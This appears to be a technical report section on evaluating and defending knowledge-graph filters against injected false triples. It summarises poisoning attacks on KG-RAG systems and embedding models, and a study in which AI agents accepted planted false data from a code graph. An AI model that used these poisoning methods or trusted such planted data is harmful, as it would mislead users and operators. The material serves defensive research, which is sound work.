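A tester can build four sets of errors, one from each source, and report recall separately for each. The random set is for checking that the filter catches crude mistakes. For the type-consistent set, the tester can favour replacements that resemble the original, as Liu and colleagues did. The errors in the third set should come from a completion or extraction model that the filter doesn't use. The fourth set contains the false triples from a hand-labelled random sample of the graph. To assess protection against attacks, the tester also needs triples designed to pass the filter, which the next section covers.

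The test should match how the filter will be used. If it checks facts on entry, the test errors have to stay out of the detector's training data. If it sweeps the graph periodically, the errors should be in the graph during training, because an injected fact would be there too. Either way, the tester should choose one threshold on separate data and keep it for every error set. Otherwise, the recall figures effectively come from different filters.

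Recall and the false-alarm rate are more useful than accuracy because the operator can combine them with an estimate of how rare false triples are. The tester can then report the expected precision and the number of triples someone would have to review.

Measuring a very low false-alarm rate takes a large sample of true triples. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.09%, a tester needs to run the filter on about 3,300 randomly chosen true triples and have it flag none of them. If it flags even one, the tester needs a larger sample.

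An average can hide poor performance on some triples, so the tester should also report results by relation and by how many links the entities have. In the Freebase data that Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues used, music accounts for over 60% of the triples, so it dominates any overall score. RotatE's mean reciprocal rank was 0.99 for units of measurement but 0.29 for books, partly because an ISBN usually appears in just one triple.

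The tester can first look up every artificial error in the whole graph, not just the training data, to avoid counting true facts as errors. Some relations in FB15K-237 link each travel destination to all 12 months of the year, so swapping one month for another always produces a true triple. Checking a newer version of the graph or a second graph can reveal more true facts.

Relations with only one correct value are the safest to corrupt. If a reliable biography gives Warsaw as Curie's birthplace, the Kraków triple is false, whereas a second occupation could well be true. For relations that allow several values, someone has to check every artificial error, or a sample large enough to estimate how many are true. They can also check a sample of the stored triples that the filter flagged, since some of those apparent false alarms will be real errors.

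Annotators also need a third label, "unknown", for triples they can neither confirm nor refute. The tester should leave these triples out of the scores and report their number. Many of them probably concern obscure people and places, so leaving them out makes the test easier than real use.

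## False triples made to pass the checks

A crafted triple is an injected fact made to satisfy the schema and look plausible, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Kraków). An attacker who uses only crafted triples can't inject absurd falsehoods, such as Curie being born in radium. How much this limits the attacker depends on their goal and on which checks the triple has to pass.

### Wrong answers of the right kind

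In the KG-RAG study by Zhao and colleagues, the attacker could add at most 20 triples per question, using only the graph's existing entities and relations. The attacker knew the question in advance, but not the correct answer, the retriever or the language model. The part of the graph around a question held about 4,200 triples on average, so the additions made up about 0.5% of it.

The false triples led to one of five wrong answers of the right kind, such as a wrong country when the question asks for a country. Zhao and colleagues chose such answers because a language model would probably ignore a person's name as the answer to "which country?", even if the retriever returned it. An attacker who wants the model to repeat a falsehood therefore has to choose an answer of the expected class even if the graph has no type check.

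They attacked four KG-RAG systems on two sets of questions about Freebase. Most of the 1,628 questions in WebQSP need only one fact, while most of the 3,531 in CWQ need a chain of facts. For comparison, they also added the same number of triples with one entity replaced at random. The table shows the F1 score of the systems' answers:

| System | WebQSP, no attack | WebQSP, random triples | WebQSP, crafted triples | CWQ, no attack | CWQ, random triples | CWQ, crafted triples |
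|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3% | 67.4% | 38.1% | 54.9% | 49.8% | 36.5% |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9% | 66.1% | 50.2% | 49.7% | 47.4% | 41.8% |
| GCR | 71.1% | 70.1% | 63.9% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 46.9% |
| G-retriever | 52.4% | 52.2% | 46.3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Random triples lowered the systems' scores by about 5 points at most, while crafted ones lowered RoG's score on WebQSP by 32 points. The crafted triples' plausible answers explain only part of this difference, because those triples also used relations relevant to the question.

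The systems often gave wrong answers alongside correct ones. On WebQSP, RoG still found at least one correct answer for 76% of the questions, down from 86% without the attack. But the average share of its answers that were correct fell from 74% to 34%, and the share of questions with exactly the right set of answers fell from 46% to 9%. (For SubgraphRAG, Zhao and colleagues describe the relative drop in this last measure as 65% in one passage, but their figures of 51.3% and 27.5% give 46%.)

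In RoG and SubgraphRAG, the only systems for which Zhao and colleagues give a breakdown, at least one false triple reached the language model for over 90% of the attacked questions. The models then rejected some of the false answers. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG repeated a wrong answer for only about half of the questions where it had retrieved one. Changing the language model helped little. RoG's F1 score on WebQSP fell by 36% to 46% of its original value with each of six models, including GPT-4.

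Zhao and colleagues tested no detector, so their results show only the damage to an unfiltered graph. A type check might have caught some of their triples. When the graph had too few suitable connections, their program linked the question to the wrong answer through a randomly chosen entity, which would often belong to the wrong class. They don't report how many triples they made this way.

### Filters tried on plausible falsehoods

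Some of the best evidence on detectors comes from work on protecting graphs from theft. *Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents AURA, a program that adds plausible false triples to its owner's graph so that a stolen copy will give wrong answers. Each entry carries an encrypted tag, and the owner's key identifies the false ones so that the system can remove them before the language model reads them. A thief without the key has to find the false triples some other way.

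To see how well a thief could do this, Wang and colleagues added 252,145 false triples to MetaQA, a graph about films with 134,741 original triples. One example of an AURA triple gives Martin Scorsese as the director of *Titanic*. They then tried four cleaning methods:

| Method | Signs of an error | Share of false triples found |
|---|---|---|
| Node2Vec check | Entities that don't fit the facts around them | 3.3% |
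| ODDBALL | Unusual patterns of links | 4.1% |
| SEKA | Both kinds of sign | 5.5% |
| TransE | A long distance between the predicted and actual tail | 19.8% |

TransE did best, but Wang and colleagues trained it on the original graph without the false triples, and a thief would not have that graph. Even so, 80.2% of the false triples survived. The false triples spoiled the answers to 94.7% of the questions that the system had answered correctly from the original graph, and they still spoiled 82.3% after the TransE cleaning. As in the attack on RoG, many spoiled answers were partly right. On MetaQA, 56.6% of the wrong answers contained the correct fact together with a false one.

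AURA uses a link prediction model to make false triples that fit the graph's structure and a language model to invent entities whose meaning fits the graph. Using both helped the triples survive cleaning. When Wang and colleagues used only one, the share that survived fell as low as 60.2%.

These results don't establish how well a filter would work against an attacker. Wang and colleagues don't report how many true triples each method removed, so it's unclear whether a stricter threshold would have caught many more false ones without removing too many true ones. About 65% of the triples in the altered graph were false, so a detector that learns what is normal from such a graph learns mostly from false triples. An attacker who wanted to avoid notice would add far fewer.

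Wang and colleagues also didn't try shapes, mined rules, source weighting or a language-model verifier. A shape that allows one release year per film would flag any film with two, as in their example of a film with a true year of 1997 and a false one of 2005. AURA gives each invented entity the same links as a real one, so a search for near-duplicates might find many of the invented ones.

An earlier study tried filters on false medical literature. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, considered an attacker who wants a drug to look relevant to a disease. Their program, Scorpius, wrote one false abstract and mixed it with 3,818,528 real ones, from which other programs built a graph of drugs, diseases and genes. An embedding model then ranked the drugs by their relevance to the disease. With a single added abstract, 71.3% of the drug–disease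 pairs rose from the top 1,000 to the top ten. (The next section explains how false triples can change learned scores.)

Yang and colleagues used a classifier to remove suspicious links before ranking the drugs. The promoted drugs still rose substantially at the classifier's low and medium settings, but less at the high setting, which removes the most links. A direct link between the drug and the disease was often too easy for the filter to detect, so Scorpius had to search for a less obvious link that would still raise the drug's rank.

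They also tested GPT-4 as a filter on the abstracts, and 78.2% of the false ones passed its strict setting. A current model might catch more, but an attacker could also use one to write the false abstracts.

### How much care a falsehood needs

If a false triple passes the filter, the language model answering the question may still detect something odd. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a code knowledge graph, which records how the parts of a large body of software fit together. The graph has 42 million nodes, and AI agents, which are language models that can call tools, query it to answer programmers' questions.

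In the main experiment, the false data described a nonexistent function that cleaned users' input before it reached a database. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues asked each model whether the software was protected against SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 30 times each. One trial timed out, and in the other 269 the model accepted the false claim. The query tool returned a fixed reply in these trials, but a repeat with a live database gave consistent results.

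The models' trust depended on how carefully the attacker had imitated the graph's conventions. With three of the models, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues compared four levels of care:

| Level of care | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious name | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasonable name, but other details look wrong | 30% | 32% | 15% |
| Name and details follow conventions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
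| Supporting records added as well | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the third row depends on how mixed answers are counted. In the main experiment, six of its 30 answers accepted the claim but added caveats, and Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues reclassified them as trusting. Without that change, the figure is 80%. They say the comparison of levels uses the stricter count, but it still lists 100%. The figures of 15% to 32% are rough because they come from only 19 or 20 trials per model.

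The wording of the question mattered even more. When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues asked for a general analysis of the code's security instead of a yes-or-no answer, trust fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models tended to hedge in these trials instead of giving a verdict. A question like "Where was Marie Curie born?" also asks for a definite answer, so the higher rates from the yes-or-no question are probably the better guide to ordinary question answering.

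How the data reached the model could also change the result. GPT-5.1 never accepted the false claim when the data was text in the prompt, but always accepted it when the same data came from a tool. Testing a model by pasting false triples into a prompt could therefore overestimate how cautious it will be in use.

Models sometimes rejected false data even when it closely imitated real data. When the false data presented insecure code as an established pattern to copy, three models each trusted it in only zero to two of ten trials. They recognised the code as bad practice whatever the graph recorded about it, so this protection depends on what the model already knows.

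Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested language models that read the graph. They did not test a schema validator, which would catch different mistakes. A type check would accept a function with a suspicious name as long as the graph listed it as a function, whereas all three models rejected it. A shape could reject an entry with the wrong file extension, which the models sometimes overlooked. If the attacker follows all the conventions, neither a validator nor a model has an obvious sign to detect.

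### Access, history and a second source

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that the most reliable defence was to give agents a read-only connection to the graph. Many agents share a single database login that can make changes, so anyone who controls one agent's session can add false data. A read-only connection prevents this whichever model the agents use, and it causes no false alarms. It doesn't protect the graph against a bad import, a dishonest administrator or false edits in an openly edited source such as Wikidata.

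Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also gave models an earlier version of the graph to compare with the current one. This helped when the attacker had added a function as a new node, because the models noticed that it was missing from the earlier version and treated it as suspicious. The paper gives no detection rate for this test, which could also flag new functions that honest programmers add.

The earlier version didn't help when the attacker had changed the properties of an existing function, for example by marking it as reviewed by the security team. Between 97% and 100% of answers relied on the altered data, because the change looked like normal maintenance. A shape wouldn't catch this either, since "reviewed by the security team" is a valid value whether or not the review took place. One suggested defense, which was not tested, is to check whether the source code contains a matching change.

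Access to a second source had a much larger effect. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave three models a tool for searching the source code, which showed that the invented function wasn't there. Trust in the graph fell from 100% to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to 25% for GPT-5-mini. The test had only ten trials per model, and the 25% is two of GPT-5-mini's eight valid trials. The models most often pointed out the contradiction and recommended further investigation.

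The second source has to contradict the graph clearly. In another trial, an agent could check records of the programmers' tasks, which contained nothing about the invented function. The agent argued that such records don't include every code change and kept its conclusion. This argument is reasonable under the open-world assumption, and it would apply equally to a biography that omits its subject's birthplace. Source code is unusually good evidence because it is what the graph is supposed to describe. For a birthplace, the closest equivalent might be a civil register, which an automatic filter can seldom consult.

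Telling the models to verify all tool results had no measurable effect. Asking them in general terms to reconsider their answers didn't help either, because it made them equally suspicious of true and false data. GPT-5-mini, for instance, rejected both in 96.7% of trials. The models did much better when Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues asked whether an attacker might have added the particular function, changing their minds in 97% to 100% of trials. But someone must already suspect the right entry to ask this question, and the study gives no false-alarm rate for it.

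### What conformity still costs

An attacker can easily pass a type check, but other checks can rule out more false triples. In the earlier example of a graph with 10,000 places, a type check leaves 9,999 false birthplaces for Curie. Suppose rules about dates and citizenship reduce these to 500. An attacker who wants any wrong answer still has 500 to choose from, but one who wants to claim that Curie was born in a particular town will fail if that town breaks a rule.

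In the published attack on KG-RAG, any of several wrong answers counts as a success. RoG put one of the attacker's five wrong answers first for about 43% of the questions in each benchmark, an average of under 9% for each wrong answer. An attacker who used all 20 triples to support a single wrong answer might get it ranked first more often, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

Facts already in the graph are another obstacle, particularly for an attacker who can add triples but not delete them. If the schema allows only one birthplace per person, the attacker has to find someone with no recorded birthplace or use a relation that allows several values.

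In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the question asked which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet, Chile's former president, to a government post. The attack gave Chile several extra official languages and Bachelet German nationality. Limiting either relation to one value would be wrong, since countries can have several official languages and people several nationalities. A mined rule might look for other links between Bachelet and Germany, but it could find some because she lived in East Germany in the 1970s.

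Where a rule does require support, the attacker may have to add further false triples, and each one gives the filter another chance. If a filter catches each crafted triple with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance that it catches at least one of $n$ is

$$1 - (1-r)^n.$$

At SEKA's recall of 5.5%, the chance of catching at least one of 20 false triples is about 68% if each is caught independently. The real chance may well be lower, because triples made in the same way tend to pass or fail together. Catching one also doesn't expose the other 19 unless the provenance record links them, for example through the same account or web page.

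If a filter checks sources, the attacker also has to find a believable one. Yang and colleagues compared two graphs of the same size, one built from peer-reviewed articles and the other from bioRxiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. When the attacker promoted a drug for a particular disease, the bioRxiv graph was more vulnerable at all three filter settings. They attribute this to the higher quality of peer-reviewed papers. If the filter accepts only peer-reviewed sources, the attacker has to get the false paper through review.

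Rare and new drugs were easier to promote in the same study, so an attacker who can choose an obscure subject may need less support. In the code graph, with a second tool, the attacker would also have to plant a false file in the source code, where other programmers normally review changes. Neither requirement deters the attacker if the pipeline discards a triple's source before anyone checks it.

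## False triples that corrupt the detector itself

Mined rules and embedding scores come from the same graph they are supposed to check. An attacker who can add triples can therefore change what the detector treats as normal, so that a false fact looks plausible or a true one looks suspicious.

### How a few triples move a rule or a vector

Suppose a program mines the rule that people were born in the city where they went to university. The graph records both facts for ten people, and the rule holds for six of them, so its confidence is 60%. An attacker then adds matching birthplaces for five more graduates. The rule now holds for 11 of 15 people, and its confidence rises to 73%. A filter that uses every rule above 70% would now use this one. Marie Curie studied in Paris, so the filter would count the rule as evidence for (Marie Curie, born in, Paris) and against the true triple, which gives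 Warsaw.

An attacker can also weaken a rule that would expose a false fact. Suppose the rule that siblings share a birthplace holds in six of ten cases and is the only rule that conflicts with the false birthplace, Kraków. Adding five pairs of siblings born in different cities lowers the rule's confidence from 60% to 40% (6 of 15).

If a rule holds in $s$ of $n$ cases and the attacker adds $k$ cases that fit it, its confidence becomes

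$$\frac{s+k}{n+k}.$$

For a rule that holds in 600 of 1,000 cases, five additions raise the confidence only from 60% to 60.2%, and reaching 73% would take 500 additions. Rules about rare relations are therefore the easiest to manipulate. Melo and Paulheim's minimum of 50 supporting cases would have excluded the university rule even after the attack.

Embeddings can shift in a similar way. In the earlier TransE example, Curie's vector plus the "born in" vector gave a point 0.1 from Warsaw and 0.4 from Kraków. Suppose the attacker adds other triples about Curie, and training on them moves her vector from (1, 2) to (1, 2.3). The sum is then 0.2 from Warsaw and 0.1 from Kraków. Kraków, the false birthplace, now scores better than Warsaw, even though nobody has added that triple to the graph.

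### Pushing down a true fact

Zhao and colleagues observe in their KG-RAG study that most earlier work on poisoning graphs measured the effect on embedding models. The usual test is link prediction. If an attack lowers a true fact's rank, a filter that uses the same score may flag that fact more often, but these tests don't measure by how much.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, assumed that the attacker knows the model's vectors. Their program works out which way to move an entity's vector to make a chosen fact less plausible, then selects the additions or deletions that should push it furthest in that direction. They targeted 100 true facts in each of two benchmarks, made all the edits at once and retrained the models. The table shows how often TransE then ranked the correct entity in the top ten:

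| Edits for each target fact | FB15k | WN18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 70% |
| Add 8 (FB15k) or 6 (WN18) triples about the target's entity | 42% | 53% |
| Delete 4 or 1 triples about the target's entity | 37% | 26% |
| Add 60 or 20 triples about neighbouring entities | 47% | 67% |
| Delete 20 or 5 triples about neighbouring entities | 44% | 68% |

Random additions about the target's entity lowered the figures only to 46% and 68%. On WN18, deleting one triple did more damage than adding six, but many graphs restrict deletion. The attack was weaker on FB15k, where entities have more links and each edit affects a vector less.

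Editing neighbouring entities is meant to evade a check that looks only at triples about the target's own entities. These edits had little effect here, but an operator who found them might still not be able to tell which fact they targeted. Zhang and colleagues say the method can also raise scores, but they tested only lowering them.

A true fact also drops in the ranking if a false one rises above it. In *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) exploited this by adding triples that lead the model to infer a false "decoy" fact, without adding the decoy itself. They tried three patterns: symmetry, in which a relation holds in both directions; inversion, as with "owns" and "is owned by"; and composition, in which two relations together imply a third.

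Their attacker has full knowledge of the model but can only add triples, at most two per target for symmetry and inversion and four for composition. The targets were true facts that the model had ranked in the top ten. Symmetry worked best. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (higher is better) for the most damaging of three versions of the symmetry attack:

| Model | WN18RR, no attack | WN18RR, random edits nearby | WN18RR, symmetry | FB15k-237, no attack | FB15k-237, symmetry |
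|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| TransE | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Each test made only a few edits per target but attacked more than 1,000 targets at once. On WN18RR, two edits per target add up to about 3% of the training triples, so the results don't show what two false triples would do on their own. The composition attack also raised TransE's score on WN18RR from 0.36 to 0.53 instead of lowering it, probably because the added triples helped the model with true facts too.

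A schema would stop some of these edits. The symmetry attack would promote Kraków as Curie's birthplace by adding (Kraków, born in, Marie Curie), which fails a type check because a city can't be born. But the reversed triple would pass for a relation such as "spouse", which links two people.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) choose which training triples to delete by estimating which ones most influenced a prediction. An operator could perhaps use the same estimates to find the triples responsible for a suspiciously good score.

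### Attacks that respect the categories

In *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Xi, Du and colleagues (2023) attacked systems that use embeddings to answer multi-step queries, such as which treatment suits the illness behind a given symptom. They let the attack add a fact only if its relation already linked entities from the same two categories. This rule excludes a city born in a person but permits the false claim that Curie was born in Kraków.

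The attacker chose a type of query and a wrong answer to promote. They had 50% or 70% of the graph's facts and knew what kind of embedding the system used, but had no access to the trained model. The table shows how often the wrong answer reached the top five. The last column, calculated from the reported increases, is for an attacker who assumed the wrong kind of embedding.

| Query | No attack | Best earlier attack, adapted | Xi and colleagues' attack | Wrong kind of embedding |
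|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability | 5% | 12% | 55% | 19% |
| Fix for a vulnerability | 4% | 4% | 59% | 26% |
| Diagnosis | 2% | 22% | 37% | 17% |
| Treatment | 10% | 36% | 86% | 60% |
| Freebase | 0% | 13% | 62% | not tested |
| WordNet | 0% | 25% | 50% | not tested |

Xi and colleagues conclude that the attack transfers between models, but for three of the four query types tested, assuming the wrong model cut the increase by more than half. The attack also became much weaker when the attacker had less than about 30% to 50% of the graph, depending on the subject. Answers to queries with more conditions were harder to manipulate because they had to satisfy every condition.

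Performance on other queries fell by at most 5 percentage points, so an operator who monitored only overall accuracy might not notice the attack. The attacker added few facts. When the attacker could also plant misleading details in users' queries, 50 to 100 facts had nearly the full effect, and 200 sometimes had less because the facts interfered with one another. The medical graph has about 5.6 million facts, so 100 would be about 0.002% of it.

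*MaSS* (2023) describes an attack that needs no access to the model. The attacker adds chains of triples that lead the model to predict a chosen false fact. For example, adding that someone works at a Kraków institute might make Kraków a more plausible birthplace for them. The added triples have to satisfy semantic constraints and leave the model's other predictions intact. *MaSS* reports that the attack worked on six embedding models and that its success depends on how plausible the triples in the chain are. Triples chosen to pass a plausibility check may therefore also be the ones that corrupt the model most effectively.

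### Damage to the whole graph

An attacker may want to make a detector unreliable in general instead of changing particular facts. In *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who can read the graph but knows neither the model nor the test facts. Their program mines rules, takes the least reliable ones and changes a relation in each to make it even less reliable. It then adds triples that the altered rules predict.

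They added false triples equal in number to 10% of the graph, or about 27,000 for FB15k-237. The table shows how often four of the seven models they tested ranked the correct entity in the top ten:

| Model | FB15k-237, no attack | FB15k-237, random additions | FB15k-237, rule-based additions | WN18RR, no attack | WN18RR, random additions | WN18RR, rule-based additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
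| TransE | 48.2% | 44.3% | 42.3% | 49.9% | 47.1% | 43.2% |
| CompGCN (graph neural network) | 53.3% | 52.6% | 53.0% | 53.8% | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| RNNLogic (rules) | 48.5% | 47.9% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 42.7% |
| NCRL (rules) | 54.1% | 49.9% | 49.2% | 60.9% | 53.0% | 43.7% |

The two rule learners' performance fell most on WN18RR, which has fewer triples per entity. Zhao and colleagues also compared the mined rules before and after the attack and found direct evidence that false triples can corrupt them. For the relation "profession" in FB15k-237, the added triples disrupted valid rules, and predictions became much less accurate. For "region", the program seems to have learned false rules with high confidence. The graph neural network, which combines information from an entity's neighbours, was barely affected.

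In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues present a newer attack that needs only the plausibility scores a model returns. It groups stored triples by score, picks one group and replaces a random part of each selected triple. In tests on eight models and five graphs, they altered 2% to 6% of the triples and report a noticeable drop in performance. The attacker has to change existing triples, which many graphs restrict, and many of the random replacements would probably fail a type check. Even so, an operator who publishes scores gives attackers useful information. The paper also describes an earlier attack in which a program learned what to add from changes in a target fact's score.

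Language models can now choose the edits as well. In *LLMAtKGE* (2025), they act as the attackers against embedding models.

The amount of editing depends largely on the attacker's goal and knowledge:

| Attack | Edits | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, lowering chosen facts | 6 or 8 additions per fact, or 20 or 60 about neighbours | The model's vectors |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, lowering chosen facts | Up to 4 additions per fact | The whole model |
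| Xi and colleagues, promoting a wrong answer | About 50 to 100 additions, with misleading queries | Much of the graph and the kind of embedding |
| *MaSS*, promoting chosen false facts | Chains of added triples | No access to the model |
| Zhao and colleagues, general damage | Additions equal to 10% of the graph | The graph |
| Memariani and colleagues, general damage | Changes to 2–6% of triples | Plausibility scores |

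Keeping the model secret makes some of these attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. Most of the models are several years old, so newer detectors may not show drops of the same size. But any detector that learns from triples an attacker can add is open to the same kind of manipulation.

### Defences and how far anyone has tested them

None of these studies tested a defence against an attacker who knew of it and adapted. Xi and colleagues came closest. They tried removing the facts that fit the model's predictions worst, using the same scoring formula that their attacker used to choose facts. The attacker therefore chose facts that this filter would tend to keep, although the attacker calculated the scores on a separate, partial copy of the graph.

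Filtering weakened the attack but also made answers to unrelated queries much less accurate. For queries about software vulnerabilities, removing 30% of the facts instead of 10% lowered the wrong answer's rate in the top five by 23 percentage points. The correct answer's rate on unrelated queries fell from 93% to 72%. In that graph, 30% is about 300,000 facts, nearly all of them presumably legitimate.

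**Training on a trusted core.** An operator can train models and mine rules only on a protected set of vetted facts, then use them to check everything else. The attacker's five graduates then don't affect the university rule, which stays at 6 of 10. But a clean model can still miss most plausible falsehoods, as TransE did in the AURA test. A small core also leaves out many obscure people, and TransE can't score their triples. An attacker who knew about the core might add harmless-looking triples and wait for the operator to admit them to it.

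**Scoring a triple with a model that hasn't seen it.** The operator can divide the graph into ten parts and score each part with a model trained on the other nine, so that no triple can improve its own score. However, *MaSS* and the attacks by Bhardwaj and colleagues work through supporting triples. If an attacker adds ten of these and the parts are random, about nine remain in the training data when the model scores the false fact. The operator can reduce this problem by leaving out all triples from the same account, web page or import together, but this requires good provenance records. An attacker who expected this could use several accounts.

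**Giving doubtful triples less weight.** CKRL, described earlier, reduces the influence of triples that fit badly. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, instead remove them from training altogether. For each relation, a small program decides which triples to keep, and an embedding model trains on those. The program then receives a reward,

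$$R = \text{average plausibility of the kept triples} + \alpha \times \text{share of triples kept}.$$

Without the second term, the program tended to keep only a few high-scoring triples and discard most of the true ones. Zhang and colleagues report substantial improvements over ordinary embedding models on noisy data. But they designed the method for accidental noise, and the reward depends on the model's own scores. If an attacker's supporting triples make a false fact look plausible, the reward favors keeping it, and the program may discard a true fact that now fits badly.

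**An operator can compare scores before and after a batch of edits.** If five new triples from one account raise a rule's confidence from 60% to 73%, the operator can hold the triples for review before using the new rule. The same comparison could show that Kraków had overtaken Warsaw as Curie's predicted birthplace. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of rules suggests that large attacks leave visible changes. However, they didn't test the comparison as a detector, and they changed far more of the graph than a careful attacker would.

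Honest edits also change scores, and an embedding model can give somewhat different scores each time it trains, even on the same data. The operator would need to retrain several times to learn how much variation is normal. An attacker who knew about the comparison could add one triple per batch, so that no single batch moved a score very far. Comparing the current graph with a much older copy would make the total change clearer, but that total would also include the effects of every honest correction made since.

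## Combining the checks and handling flagged triples

Each check described so far misses some false triples, and some are too slow to run on every edit. An operator who combines them has to decide which checks to run on each triple and what to do when a triple fails one.

### An admission procedure

Before the language model can retrieve a new triple, the pipeline can take it through six steps:

| Step | What the pipeline does | Main cost |
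|---|---|---|
| 1. Provenance and permissions | Records the source, account, program and time, and blocks anyone without permission to write | Storage and administration |
| 2. Constraints | Tests classes, dates and formats | Writing and maintaining the shapes |
| 3. Conflicts | Looks for a different stored value where the relation allows only one | A database query |
| 4. Scores | Applies mined rules, embeddings and source weights | Regular retraining |
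| 5. Outside evidence | Has a language model compare the triple with independent documents | Minutes per triple |
| 6. Human review | Sends the unresolved cases to a person | Staff time |

Suppose a new account adds (Marie Curie, born in, Kraków) and cites a web page that appeared last week. The pipeline records the account and the page, and the triple passes the constraints. If the graph already lists Warsaw as her birthplace, the pipeline finds the conflict and can look for a biography to determine which city is correct. If the graph lists no birthplace, the pipeline finds no conflict, and the triple will probably get a good plausibility score.

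If the operator checks only low-scoring triples against outside evidence, a triple crafted to score well would skip the check most likely to catch it. Better reasons to verify a triple are that it has only one source, its source is new, or a wrong answer based on it would do serious harm. The pipeline can also verify a small random share of the rest, which lets the operator estimate how many false triples would otherwise get in.

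If every triple has to pass every check, the order doesn't affect which triples get in, only how much computation the checks take. Running the fastest checks first means the slower ones don't have to process triples that have already failed. Constraints also give the same result every time, and the wording of an attacker's page can't change it. When a shape rejects a true triple, the operator can find the rule responsible and correct it.

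But on a fairly clean graph, nearly all triples pass the fast checks, so the order of the checks alone saves little time. Suppose 10,000 new triples arrive each day and a web-based check takes seven minutes per triple. Checking all of them would take about 1,170 hours of processing a day, and rejecting 1% beforehand would save only 12 of those hours. If 95% of the triples skipped the web check, it would take 58 hours. Choosing which triples skip the web check therefore matters more than the order of the checks.

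### Misses that aren't independent

Suppose three checks each catch 80% of false triples. If their misses are independent, a false triple gets past all three with probability

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.008,$$

or 0.8%. Of ten false triples, an average of 0.08 would get in.

If an attacker crafts triples that always pass the first two checks, such as a type check and an embedding score, only the third check can stop them. If it still catches 80%, two of the ten survive on average, 25 times as many as in the first calculation. The third check may also do worse on crafted triples than it did in its own test.

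In general, the chance of getting past all three is

$$P(\text{pass 1}) \times P(\text{pass 2} \mid \text{pass 1}) \times P(\text{pass 3} \mid \text{pass 1 and 2}).$$

Testing each check separately gives only the first of these factors. To get the other two, a tester has to run the whole procedure on the same crafted triples. Checks are less likely to share mistakes if they use different evidence, so checking a triple against a biography adds more to a mined rule than an embedding score from the same graph does.

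Adding checks produces more false alarms. If three checks each flag 5% of true triples independently, a pipeline that rejects anything with a flag will reject about 14% of the true ones. Requiring two flags cuts this to about 0.7%, but then triples crafted to pass two of the checks would always get into the graph. A better compromise is to let only the schema constraints reject a triple outright and use the other checks to decide which triples need verification.

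### The cost of verification and review

In *FactCheck*, a thesis that preceded the benchmark of the same name, Shami (2025) found that checking each fact against web pages took about seven minutes and about 1,550 tokens per model. At that speed, checking a million triples one after another would take over 13 years, although a pipeline can run many checks at once.

Models are much cheaper when they answer from memory. In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026) report that four models judged 50,000 triples for $34, or about 0.07 cents per triple. But the verdicts were unreliable. On DBpedia, DeepSeek-V3 rejected 82% of the false triples and also 48% of the true ones.

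Marchesin and colleagues therefore use the models' verdicts only to choose which triples people should check. They want to estimate the share of a graph's triples that are true. The models judge every triple, and a program averages the verdicts for each head entity and groups entities with similar averages. People then label random triples from each group, in proportion to its size, until the margin of error is at most five percentage points. Grouping reduces the number of labels needed if triples within a group are similar in accuracy. Only the human labels count towards the estimate, so bad verdicts can't bias it, though they can waste effort.

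The table compares this with the best existing sampling method, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs:

| Dataset | Triples labelled, existing method | Triples labelled, with model verdicts | Hours, existing method | Hours, with model verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL | 116 | 54 | 1.45 | 0.67 |
| DBpedia | 224 | 195 | 2.57 | 2.24 |
| FactBench | 252 | 200 | 2.89 | 2.30 |

The method reduced expert time by 54% on NELL but only 13% on DBpedia, where the verdicts poorly predicted which entities had accurate triples. These times come from a formula that allows 45 seconds to identify an entity and 25 seconds to check a fact. Marchesin and colleagues also assume that an expert costs $5.71 per triple, or almost $300 an hour if each triple takes 70 seconds. Their estimate that the method cuts the cost on NELL from $1,987 to $926, with three experts per triple, may therefore overstate the saving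 in dollars.

A sample like this can show how accurate a graph is, but it is unlikely to include an injected fact. In a graph of a million triples with 100 injected facts, a random sample of 200 has only about a 2% chance of containing one. Reviewers looking for injected facts would do better to focus on new triples from new sources.

### Four ways to treat a flagged triple

Once a check has flagged a triple, the operator has several options:

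| Action | If the triple is false | If the triple is true |
|---|---|---|
| Reject it | It never reaches the language model | The graph loses a fact |
| Quarantine it | It stays out of answers during review | Users have to wait for it |
| Lower its weight | It may still reach the model | It may lose out to a false value |
| Show both values | Users see it beside the true value | Users see it beside a false value |

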